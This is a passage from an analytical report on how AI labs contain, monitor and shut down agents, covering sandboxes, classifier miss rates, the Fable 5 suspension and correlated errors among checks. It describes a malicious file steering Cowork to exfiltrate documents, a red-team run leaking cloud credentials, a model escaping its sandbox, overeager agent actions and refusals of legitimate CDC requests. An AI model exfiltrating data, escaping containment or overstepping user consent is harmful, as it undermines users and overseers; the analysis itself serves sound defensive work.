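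Anthropic therefore accepted that the system would miss about ten more of every hundred overeager actions so that it would needlessly block about 810 fewer of every 10,000 harmless ones. This may be a good trade for a coding tool, since people will switch off a safety feature they find unbearable. A bank might prefer the stricter setting if the agent were changing its systems. Customers can edit the rules on what to block, but Anthropic chose how cautious the released system would be.

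The 17% is also a rough estimate. It amounts to about nine misses out of 52, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so oversteps that nobody noticed are missing. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but warns that it may be less safe than carefully reviewing every action.

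### A container, a sandbox and a virtual machine

The chat product claude.ai can write code and run it on Anthropic's servers. Each session gets a container, a walled-off space whose files disappear when the session ends. gVisor, an open-source sandbox that Google developed, separates the code in the container from the server's own operating system. Because Claude can't access the user's computer, most of the security work went into protecting Anthropic's infrastructure and keeping customers apart from one another. The tradeoff is that the agent can't use the user's local files or keep a lasting workspace.

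Claude Code runs on the user's own machine and needs access to files, commands and the network to be useful. Its sandbox relies on Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or on bubblewrap, an open-source Linux tool. The agent can read files and write within its workspace, but has no network access by default. Anthropic published the sandbox code, so outsiders can check it. The weak point is a process outside the sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command. A tired user or a persuasive injected instruction could get that process to run a command unconfined.

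Claude Cowork does general office work on a desktop computer. Anthropic didn't expect its users to judge shell commands and wanted a boundary that wouldn't depend on them, so it put the agent in a full virtual machine. Apple on macOS and Microsoft on Windows supply the hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and isolates them from the rest of the computer. The only user files visible inside the virtual machine are those in a chosen workspace folder and Claude's settings folder. Passwords stay outside, in the computer's keychain. Users can make a folder read-only or let Claude edit files without deleting them, and a company's administrators can restrict which folders employees may share.

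In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside had the authority to grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved out local tool servers, the programs that connect Claude to other software on the computer, partly because they were hard to audit inside and often needed to reach local databases anyway. Anthropic judges that moving the control loop reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still limits what the agent's code can reach. That is plausible, but Anthropic changed the boundary around its own agent to make the product more reliable, and it made the security judgment itself.

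### What held, what failed and who noticed

Anthropic reports that the standard components in all three products (gVisor, the hypervisors, and seccomp, a Linux kernel filter) were dependable, and that the flaws were in what its own engineers had built around them.

The most consequential failure was in Cowork's egress control. A proxy, a program through which all network traffic passes, allowed connections only to approved domains, including the one for Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to call the model. An outside party reported that a malicious file could get Claude to send workspace documents through that domain to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed this because the domain was approved. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as permission to use every function available there, including functions nobody considered when approving it.

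To fix the leak, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that rejects any API request without the token issued for that session. The check had to be there because Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other API customer. Supporters of integration can fairly cite this repair, since Anthropic controlled the virtual machine, the tokens and the API, and could change the product without negotiating with another company. However, another company that built its own agent on Claude could probably have added a similar filter, because it would know which credentials its virtual machine should use. The advantage seems to come mainly from owning the harness and the virtual machine, and less from owning the model.

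Anthropic itself found another weakness in a February 2026 exercise. One of its researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Defenses in the model are designed to catch actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the leak.

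Anthropic depended on outsiders to find the rest. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, reports to its vulnerability disclosure program included three ways code could run in Claude Code before the user had consented to anything. Anthropic responded by delaying the use of a project's settings until the user agrees to trust the folder. Corporate security teams raised a further problem with Cowork's virtual machine. People outside Anthropic brought to light three of the four risks that the May 2026 account lists as missed. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so the proportion may not hold for all the flaws in its products, but a company has little reason to exaggerate how much it missed.

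This supports outside checkpoints less than it first appears to. Apple wrote the virtualization software that Cowork uses on a Mac, but it doesn't decide which folders the virtual machine contains or control particular uploads. Anthropic benefits from the years that attackers and engineers have spent on Apple's code, without Apple overseeing the agent. A fully integrated lab could get much of that benefit by running gVisor on its own servers, as Anthropic already does. There is more reason to worry about a lab that replaces mature components with its own, as OpenAI might if it wrote an operating system for its reported phone.

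The comparison between old and new code is also a little unfair to Anthropic's engineers. A hypervisor has the well-understood job of keeping whatever runs inside a virtual machine from getting out. The proxy had to determine which uses of Anthropic's API were legitimate, and no standard component did that. A better hypervisor would not have prevented the leak, because the files left by a route that the product needed. Mature code also contains undiscovered bugs. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Dark Reading, relays Microsoft's statement that its November security update fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 100 in March. Microsoft executives said AI models were getting better at finding and exploiting such flaws.

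The outsiders who reported the problems could run and examine the software on their own computers, though they had no power to block Anthropic's agents. Independent researchers can examine less of an agent that works entirely on a lab's cloud machine, as OpenAI's dots normally do, even if the boundary around it is stronger.

### The customer's security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on their employees' computers. It records what programs do, looks for signs of an attack and can often intervene during one. This gives the customer an outside check on any agent that runs on those computers.

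Cowork's virtual machine isolated Claude from the rest of the computer, but it also blocked the view of security software, which could observe only one opaque hypervisor process. Security teams asked Anthropic why their tools couldn't see the agent's work. As an interim measure, Anthropic let administrators export event logs after the fact, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. Moving the control loop out of the virtual machine didn't solve the problem, because the agent's code still runs inside.

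Anthropic chose the strongest local boundary available to protect users who couldn't supervise the agent themselves. That boundary also blocked the view of the people whose job is to supervise the computer, which Anthropic doesn't seem to have intended. For customers with such staff, the limits on the agent became stricter but harder to check, and a lab that tested only whether the agent could escape would have recorded an improvement.

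### Chrome's lists of sites

In Chrome, Google supplies the model, the harness and the browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that mixes probabilistic checks and hard boundaries. A planning model reads web pages and proposes each step. Any page might contain injected instructions, so a second model built with Gemini, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the step serves the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the proposed step, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it kept web content away from auto mode's classifier.

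The more distinctive part of Chrome's design limits the agent by origin, which is roughly an individual website. Browsers have long kept one site from reading another's data, but an agent that gathers information on one site and uses it on the next could carry data between them. The design therefore gives each task two lists, one of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Because the browser knows which site each part of a page came from, it can, for instance, keep an unrelated site's advertisement from reaching the model.

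The browser can strictly enforce the lists, but which sites belong on them depends on a probabilistic decision. A gating function makes that decision, and when the planner proposes a new site, a variant of the critic judges whether the site is relevant. If it wrongly approves a malicious site, the browser will enforce the wrong list. The first version was also simpler than the full design, tracking only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

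Some of Chrome's other rules leave less to judgment. The browser checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and asks for confirmation before the agent opens one. It allows model-generated web addresses only if they are known and public, since a made-up address could carry private information to an attacker. The model has no direct access to stored passwords. Parker makes a weaker promise about purchases and messages, writing that the agent "will try to" pause for permission before completing them.

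Owning the browser helps Google because it can cut off information before the model receives it. A browser company using another lab's model could do the same, and it would add a different opinion about what the limits should be. In Chrome, Google writes the list of sensitive sites, trains the critic and decides how much friction users will tolerate. Outside researchers can test the result for rewards of up to $20,000, but they don't set the rules.

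### Windows and the customer's ceiling

Microsoft began with the operating system. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) introduced an agent workspace, off by default, in which an agent has its own user account and desktop, separate from those of the person it works for. Microsoft promised to defend the boundaries beneath the workspace under its usual servicing criteria, which determine the flaws it treats as security vulnerabilities and fixes.

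The preview showed that the protection a boundary offers depends on what it encloses. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), turning the feature on initially gave agents read and write access to six common folders, including Documents, Desktop and Pictures, where many people keep the files they would want to protect. Later preview builds asked for consent and let users set each agent's access to "always," "ask every time" or "never." This made the hard boundary depend on a permission prompt again, with the same risk of prompt fatigue.

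In June 2026 Microsoft announced a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer lists the files and network destinations that an agent needs, and Windows blocks the rest. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a light form of isolation for quick coding tasks and a separate session for longer ones. In a separate session, Windows attributes all of the agent's activity to the agent's own identity, so administrators can tell it apart from the employee's. This avoids some of the opacity that Cowork's customers complained about. Microsoft also planned to add small virtual machines with hardware-backed isolation, because research shows language models getting better at escaping sandboxes. These virtual machines may bring back the visibility problem unless Microsoft gives security software a way to monitor activity inside them.

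The documentation for the early code warned against treating any MXC profile as a security boundary, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *At Build 2026 Microsoft sets up Windows as an OS for AI* (2026). Microsoft made the system generally available in October, and its post *Microsoft Execution Containers* states the principle behind it: "An agent cannot be its own security authority." Microsoft's cloud engineers had reached a similar position with Azure SRE Agent. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, explains that human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials kept it autonomous but increased the risk. The team therefore moved control out of the model and into the software environment around it.

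Limits can be enforced independently of the agent but still depend on the company that made it. With MXC, the developer normally writes the policy that Windows enforces. If a lab requests too much access for its own agent, Windows will reliably enforce a limit that is too loose.

On computers that an employer manages, the employer's IT department can overrule an agent's developer. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, from November 2026, shows how the department can limit agents' folder and network access through Intune, Microsoft's device management service. When an agent requests a container, Windows checks the request against those limits and refuses anything that exceeds them. An IT department could, for example, let an agent work on a project's code but deny it the folder that holds credentials. The first agents covered were GitHub Copilot CLI, from a Microsoft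 subsidiary, and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Microsoft owns the layer that confines both agents, but the customer decides the most access either can have. OpenAI has worked with Microsoft on the system, but it can't loosen the customer's limits.

The ceiling applies only to agents that use MXC and that Microsoft's security software can identify. ThreatRoundup reports that administrators can find 60 types of agents on Windows computers, including Claude Code, and restrict the ones they haven't approved. One tool for doing so can cut the entire computer off from company resources until the employee removes the software. In preview, that tool couldn't select editor extensions, standalone programs or packages from npm, a popular source of developer tools, although coding agents often come in these forms.

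A home user has no IT department to cap an agent's permissions. Windows can still enforce a policy on a lab's agent, but the limits will be the ones the lab requested, plus whatever the user remembers to refuse.

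## Who can shut an agent down, and how fast?

If a lab has given its agent too much access and the user has approved every permission prompt, the remaining option is to stop the agent. Supporters of integration expect a single owner to do this fastest. But an agent can keep doing damage after its model stops producing output, so it matters which parts of the system each company can switch off.

### Five steps to a full stop

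A company might ask its agent to tidy a customer database, and the agent might misunderstand the task. By the time anyone notices, it could have started a script that deletes records, logged in to the company's email service, and given part of the customer list to two sub-agents that are now writing to customers.

Refusing new model requests stops the agent from planning anything further, but a script it has already started can keep deleting records without the model. Someone has to stop the running process, which may mean ending the script or the harness, or shutting down the whole computer. Someone also has to revoke the agent's credentials, because an email login may work from any machine, and the agent may have copied it into a file or a sub-agent's instructions. Any sub-agents need stopping too, and they may run on other computers or use other models. Finally, someone has to undo the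 effects where possible. A backup can restore deleted records, but no one can undo an email that a customer has already read.

Stopping an agent quickly can also destroy evidence. For instance, the containers claude.ai uses lose their files when a session ends, so investigators would have to rely on whatever logs Anthropic keeps elsewhere.

| Step | Who can take it in an integrated stack | Who can take it in a divided stack | What may continue anyway |
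|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new model requests | The lab | Whoever hosts the model: the lab, a cloud company or the customer | Scripts already running, or a harness that switches to another model |
| Stop the running process | The lab, if the agent works on the lab's cloud computer | The harness operator, the user, the employer or the cloud company | Jobs the agent started on other machines |
| Revoke credentials | The lab for tokens it issued, and outside services for the rest | Each service separately | Use of data the agent has already copied |
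| Stop sub-agents | The lab, if they all run on its systems | Each sub-agent's operator | Any sub-agent that nobody recorded |
| Undo effects | Mostly banks, websites and recipients | Mostly banks, websites and recipients | Whatever people have already read or acted on |

Integration reduces the number of parties involved in the first four steps, but has little effect on the last. If a dot buys the wrong plane ticket, OpenAI still needs the airline or the card network to return the money.

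*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how an organization has less control when its agents deal with those of other organizations. An organization that governs every agent in a system has "unilateral reach" over all of them. On a platform shared with other organizations, it loses that reach and depends on agreed rules. On the open internet, there may be no central authority to enforce any rules. OpenAI could stop a dot that was negotiating with a hotel's booking agent, but the hotel's agent could still act on what the dot had already told it.

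### The evening Fable 5 went off

The best-documented shutdown of 2026 involved a whole model. Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told administration officials on the night of June 11 that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of the companies that host its models. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

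The models remained available after that deadline. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic received a written directive at 5:21pm, and a US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department. The directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers. Its other models remained available.

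Cutting off access took several hours. Anthropic announced the suspension on Claude's status page at 8:50pm (IsDown, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026). At 9:01pm the software developer Simon Willison (2026) could still use Fable in claude.ai and Claude Code. He ran a script that sent "hi" to the model through Anthropic's API about once a minute. Fable still answered at 9:57pm. At 9:59pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived, he got an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

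That interval is an upper limit on how long the technical work took. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other officials were still talking with the administration after learning the controls were coming, and the final switch may have taken only minutes. Even so, the delay is long compared with the time agents need to act. OpenAI's internal model took about an hour to find a hole in its sandbox and post its contest entry.

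Other companies also cut off access to the model on their services. At 9:26pm, Amazon's cloud division posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models (reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable the same day in every version of Copilot, its coding assistant. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* announced the same for customers using the model through Vercel's gateway. Anthropic later promised to restore access on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well.

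Amazon's notice suggests that Anthropic couldn't switch off Bedrock by itself and had to ask Amazon to do it. Amazon had little reason to refuse, since its own report had started the affair. A cloud company that doubted the order, or was in a contract dispute with the lab, might have taken longer.

### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking its own subscribers' passports would have solved only part of the problem, because requests from Copilot or a bank's internal tool reach Anthropic under the business's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, warns that compliance extends to API calls within internal tools and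 autonomous agents.

How narrowly a lab can target a shutdown depends on how much it knows about its users. A fully integrated lab, with phones and a digital wallet as well as a model, would know more about them and might be able to cut off fewer innocent people. It would also hold identity records on all its users, including those who made only ordinary requests.

Removing Fable didn't necessarily stop the agents that were using it. Anthropic had disabled the model, but the harnesses, scripts and credentials around it belonged to thousands of customers. A harness with an automatic fallback could have sent its next request to Opus 4.8 or to a rival's model and continued the same task. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to review this kind of routing. After Fable returned, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) recommended fallbacks to Vercel's customers so that they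 would still get an answer when a safety classifier blocked a request. Fallbacks are sensible for a business that wants its software to keep working, but they also mean that anyone who needs to halt a dangerous agent can't rely on cutting off one model.

Restoring access took much longer than cutting it off. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1, more than 18 days after Willison lost access. It was working on Amazon Bedrock, a partner cloud, the same day, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

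Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier and left the underlying model unchanged. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless coding work. Some users complained that the model also refused basic biology questions after its return, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI.

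### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

Anthropic could stop Fable because it and its partners ran the servers. It could not stop the copies of Claude in the Pentagon's national security systems, and this became a central fact in two lawsuits.

In a contract dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a supply chain risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo written to justify the designation that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The Pentagon saw a remote off switch, which supporters of integrated oversight count as a safety feature, as a reason to remove the product.

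Anthropic replied that it had no such switch. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company told a federal appeals court in Washington that it could neither see what deployed models were doing nor control them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, describes Anthropic's evidence on this point as unrebutted. A deployed model is static, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or read the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor in Claude Gov, the version for national security users, scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic never receives the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The two restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

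The government's argument changed as these facts came out. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, a second declaration discussed only the risk from model updates. By summary judgment, the government was concerned that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. But a new version completely replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it before approving it. The California court noted that many defense suppliers could try to hide an unwanted function in an update. It ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and that the designation was contrary to law.

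The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on September 25, when it reviewed a separate designation under a 2018 supply chain law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. On this view, Anthropic can influence what happens on the Pentagon's network without being connected to it, because it shapes each version of Claude before handing it over.

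Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the oral argument in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

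Anthropic can train a model to refuse certain requests wherever it runs, but this is a poor substitute for shutting it down. The company has to choose the refusals before delivering the model and can't aim them later at one operation or one runaway agent. The model can also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

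Government agencies could stop using Claude on their own, and some did so quickly. After President Trump ordered agencies on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's products, the federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks, and the Treasury removed Claude from its systems within about a week. The Pentagon had called the risk unacceptable but gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a contradiction that Anthropic pointed out in court. The Pentagon probably allowed more time because it depended on Claude more than the other agencies did. A customer can have complete technical control over an agent and still be unable to switch it off in practice because too much of the customer's work depends on it.

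### Agents on users' own machines

OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that people can run on their own computers with a choice of models. If a user connects it to Claude, Anthropic can refuse the requests and ban the account, but the user can then switch to another lab's model and keep the same files and instructions. The program's developers can withdraw the download or publish a fix, but that doesn't remove copies people have already installed. An employer can block the program on managed computers, as Microsoft's tools allow for many coding agents, and a bank can cancel the card that the agent uses. Only whoever controls the machine can stop all of the agent's local work, and even they can't cancel a payment that has gone through.

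Making a model's weights downloadable removes another way to shut it down. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement. The developer can close its own hosted service, and a cloud company can cut off a customer, but a copy on a private server will keep running. Anthropic is in a similar position with Claude in the Pentagon's systems, but the Pentagon has its own security staff, and a court or Congress can give it orders. The Pentagon is also a known customer, while nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded an open model.

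The June directive could achieve only a limited amount because other models had some of the same abilities. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several could identify the same software vulnerabilities. One of them, a Chinese model with downloadable weights called Kimi K2.7, could also write the one working demonstration of an attack. If the government was worried about that technique, taking Fable away from paying customers did not stop anyone with a copy of Kimi from using it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, had also read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response seemed out of line with its contents. The administration may have been thinking of more than the report, since one official said that no other model had reached Mythos's level.

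People who plan serious misuse have good reason to run their agents this way. If they do, a hosting company, a bank or the victim's own security team will be the first able to stop them, no matter how much of the stack any AI lab owns.

### What integration adds to speed

Anthropic cut off Fable worldwide in one evening, although it makes no phone or operating system. Willison's script, which was not an Anthropic product, lost access to the model the same evening as Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic could act this quickly because it hosted the model, and owning the user's device would not have made this step faster.

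Integration makes more difference to the next three steps. OpenAI can freeze a dot's cloud computer, along with any scripts and sub-agents on it, and can also cut off the dot's access to the model. When Claude Code runs on a developer's laptop, Anthropic can cut off its access to the model, but the developer or employer usually has to stop any script that is already running. Owning the laptop's operating system might let a lab end the script remotely, but so might moving the agent to the lab's own cloud, as OpenAI has mostly done.

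Having several owners can slow a shutdown or speed it up, depending on how many of them need to act. Suppose a model host, a harness operator and a cloud company each have a 50% chance of acting within an hour, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop the agent, perhaps by cutting off the layer it runs, the chance that the agent stops within the hour is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three must act, because the agent holds a live password at each company, the chance is 0.5³, or 12.5%. A single owner of all three layers with the same 50% chance of acting would stop the agent half the time in either case. Integration therefore helps most with revoking credentials and finding sub-agents, where missing one can let the agent's work continue. It can make things worse when action at one layer would be enough to stop the agent and the owner doesn't want to act.

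This reluctance seems to have caused more delay on June 12 than the technical work did. Almost a day passed between Amazon's call to the government and the end of access, and less than five hours of that came after the written order. Before the order, officials were assessing the report and trying to persuade Anthropic, which thought the finding was minor. An integrated lab can carry out its own decision quickly, but owning more layers doesn't help it recognize that it should stop.

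When a single agent has started deleting files, even a few minutes of human discussion is too long. Automatic monitors, like the one that can pause a dot, are more useful then. A lab can use them on its own product and on some API customers' agents. Recalling the whole model is better suited to a flaw that researchers have found before many attackers have used it.

### The cost of stopping too much

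Making a shutdown easier to carry out also makes it easier to do by mistake. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and all of its users lost access, including Americans whom the order did not cover. Greenberg Traurig told companies to search for integrations that might call the model without their knowledge. It also warned that switching models could require a new review of customer commitments, data handling and validation. TestingCatalog's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after export order* reproduces a secondhand account of a San Francisco entrepreneur who lost access to Fable while it was building software.

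A rough test is whether the harm a shutdown can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the warning is right, *H* is the harm if nobody acted, *r* is the share of that harm the shutdown would prevent, and *C* is the loss to everyone who depends on the service. If a warning has a 10% chance of being right and the shutdown would prevent half of the harm, *H* has to be more than 20 times *C* to justify the shutdown. If the shutdown would prevent only 5% of the harm because attackers can easily switch to another model, *H* has to be more than 200 times *C*.

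In June, Anthropic was in effect arguing that *r* was close to zero, because other models could do what Amazon's researchers had done. The government seems to have thought that *H* might be enormous. It gave Anthropic no written details of its concern, and most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, so outsiders can't be confident who was right. From what is known, the order looks much broader than the threat described in the report. A short pause would have been easier to defend. Because *C* grows with every day of an outage, a government or lab that can restore a service quickly can justify shutting it down on weaker evidence.

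Narrower shutdowns also disrupt fewer users. Anthropic had planned to watch for successful attacks on Fable's safeguards and shut them down individually, and it kept customers' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to do so. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident. If the plan had worked, though, Anthropic would have cut off a person who misused Fable without interrupting a hospital that used the same model to schedule its nurses.

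How an agent stops matters as well as how many agents stop. A dot that halts after buying a flight but before booking the hotel leaves its owner with a flight and nowhere to stay, and an agent that halts while moving a company's records may leave two incomplete databases. When a lab recalls a model over a flaw like the one Amazon found, it can let agents finish or reverse the current step. If an attacker has taken over an agent, an immediate stop is safer, even though it leaves work half done, because one more step may send out the data.

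Customers who can't risk a sudden outage can instead run a model on their own servers. The Pentagon already runs Claude this way. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that the suspension gives other countries a strong incentive to develop their own models or find less restrictive suppliers. Every mistaken or politically motivated shutdown strengthens that incentive, and a lab can't cut off a customer who has switched to a model the lab doesn't host.

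## Is one owner's set of checks as good as checks by separate parties?

A company that owns every layer can still check its agents several times, with one check in the harness, another on the cloud computer and a third on payments, and let any of them block an action. Outside checkpoints take time and money, so they are worth having only if they catch harmful actions that one more in-house check would miss.

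### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose that two checks examine every action and that either can block it. A harmful action then gets through only if both miss it. If *p* and *q* are the miss rates of the two checks, and *r* is the correlation between their misses:

P(both miss) = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The first term is the chance that two independent checks both fail, and the second adds the extra chance that comes from their tendency to miss the same actions. When *r* is 0, a miss by one check doesn't change the chance that the other misses the same action. A higher *r* means this tendency is stronger.

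Anthropic's auto mode, which approves or blocks Claude Code's actions, missed 17% of overeager actions in testing. Anthropic could add a second check that misses only 10%. If the same team built it on the same assumptions, so that the two checks' misses had a correlation *r* of 0.5, both checks would miss 1.7% + 5.6%, or 7.3%, of overeager actions. If a customer's security team instead ran a weaker check that missed 30%, with misses unrelated to auto mode's, both checks would miss 0.17 × 0.30, or 5.1%.

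The security team's weaker check works better alongside auto mode because it catches more of the harmful actions that auto mode lets through. The in-house check catches 90% of all harmful actions but only about 57% of those that get past auto mode, while the security team catches 70% of both. The team would lose this advantage if it missed more than about 43% of the actions that get past auto mode.

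Only the 17% miss rate was measured. The other miss rates and both correlations are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If the security team's misses had a correlation of just 0.13 with auto mode's, the two arrangements would be equally good.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Some proposed making critical programs, such as flight controls, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and having the system follow the majority output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained why such programs tend to fail together even if the teams never talk to each other.

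Their model starts from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. For any input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value under independence. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

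The same reasoning applies to checks on an agent. If 85% of harmful actions are easy to recognize and each check misses 5% of them, while the other 15% are hard and each check misses 85% of those, then each check misses 17% overall. Two checks from separate companies would both miss 11%, compared with 2.9% if their misses were independent, and *r* would be about 0.58. The hard cases might resemble those auto mode most often missed, in which the user seemed to have agreed to something but hadn't. Another company's classifier could easily make the same mistake.

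Adding more programs also helps less than it would if the programs failed independently. Using an invented but plausible spread of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that five programs would fail about 100 times less often than one, compared with more than 100,000 times less often if failures were independent.

A year later, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding when to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran them on a million test cases. If the programs had failed independently, at the rates observed for each, more than one would have failed on about 126 cases. More than one failed on 1,255, including two cases on which eight failed together. Some programmers had made the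 same mistakes, such as overlooking one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so working at separate institutions didn't prevent programmers from making the same errors.

A different method may help more than a different team. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analyzes an experiment in which students looked for faults planted in two railway signaling programs. Some read the code and others ran tests. In the second program, code readers missed 44% of the faults on average and testers missed 49%. According to the model, two code readers would both miss 25% of the faults, but a code reader and a tester would both miss only 18%, below the 22% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation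 between the methods' misses was slightly negative (about −0.15) because the methods had opposite weaknesses. For example, one fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers. In the first program, combining the methods also beat using two code readers, but by less.

For agents, this favors checks that rely on different evidence. A classifier can estimate whether the user would want a purchase, a card network can compare it with the customer's usual spending, and a hard boundary can cap the amount. One lab could combine all three if it owned enough of the stack. Separate ownership makes different methods more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

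### Different companies, similar models

Many automated checks are themselves language models, so it matters whether models from different companies make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points to this agreement, and about seven on another leaderboard. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even across companies.

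In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how such similarity affects models that judge other models. Their metric, CAPA, measures how much more two models agree than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks.

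Judges' higher scores for similar models were partly deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and score remained. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a more accurate Llama model. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. The study shows association, not causation, and measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

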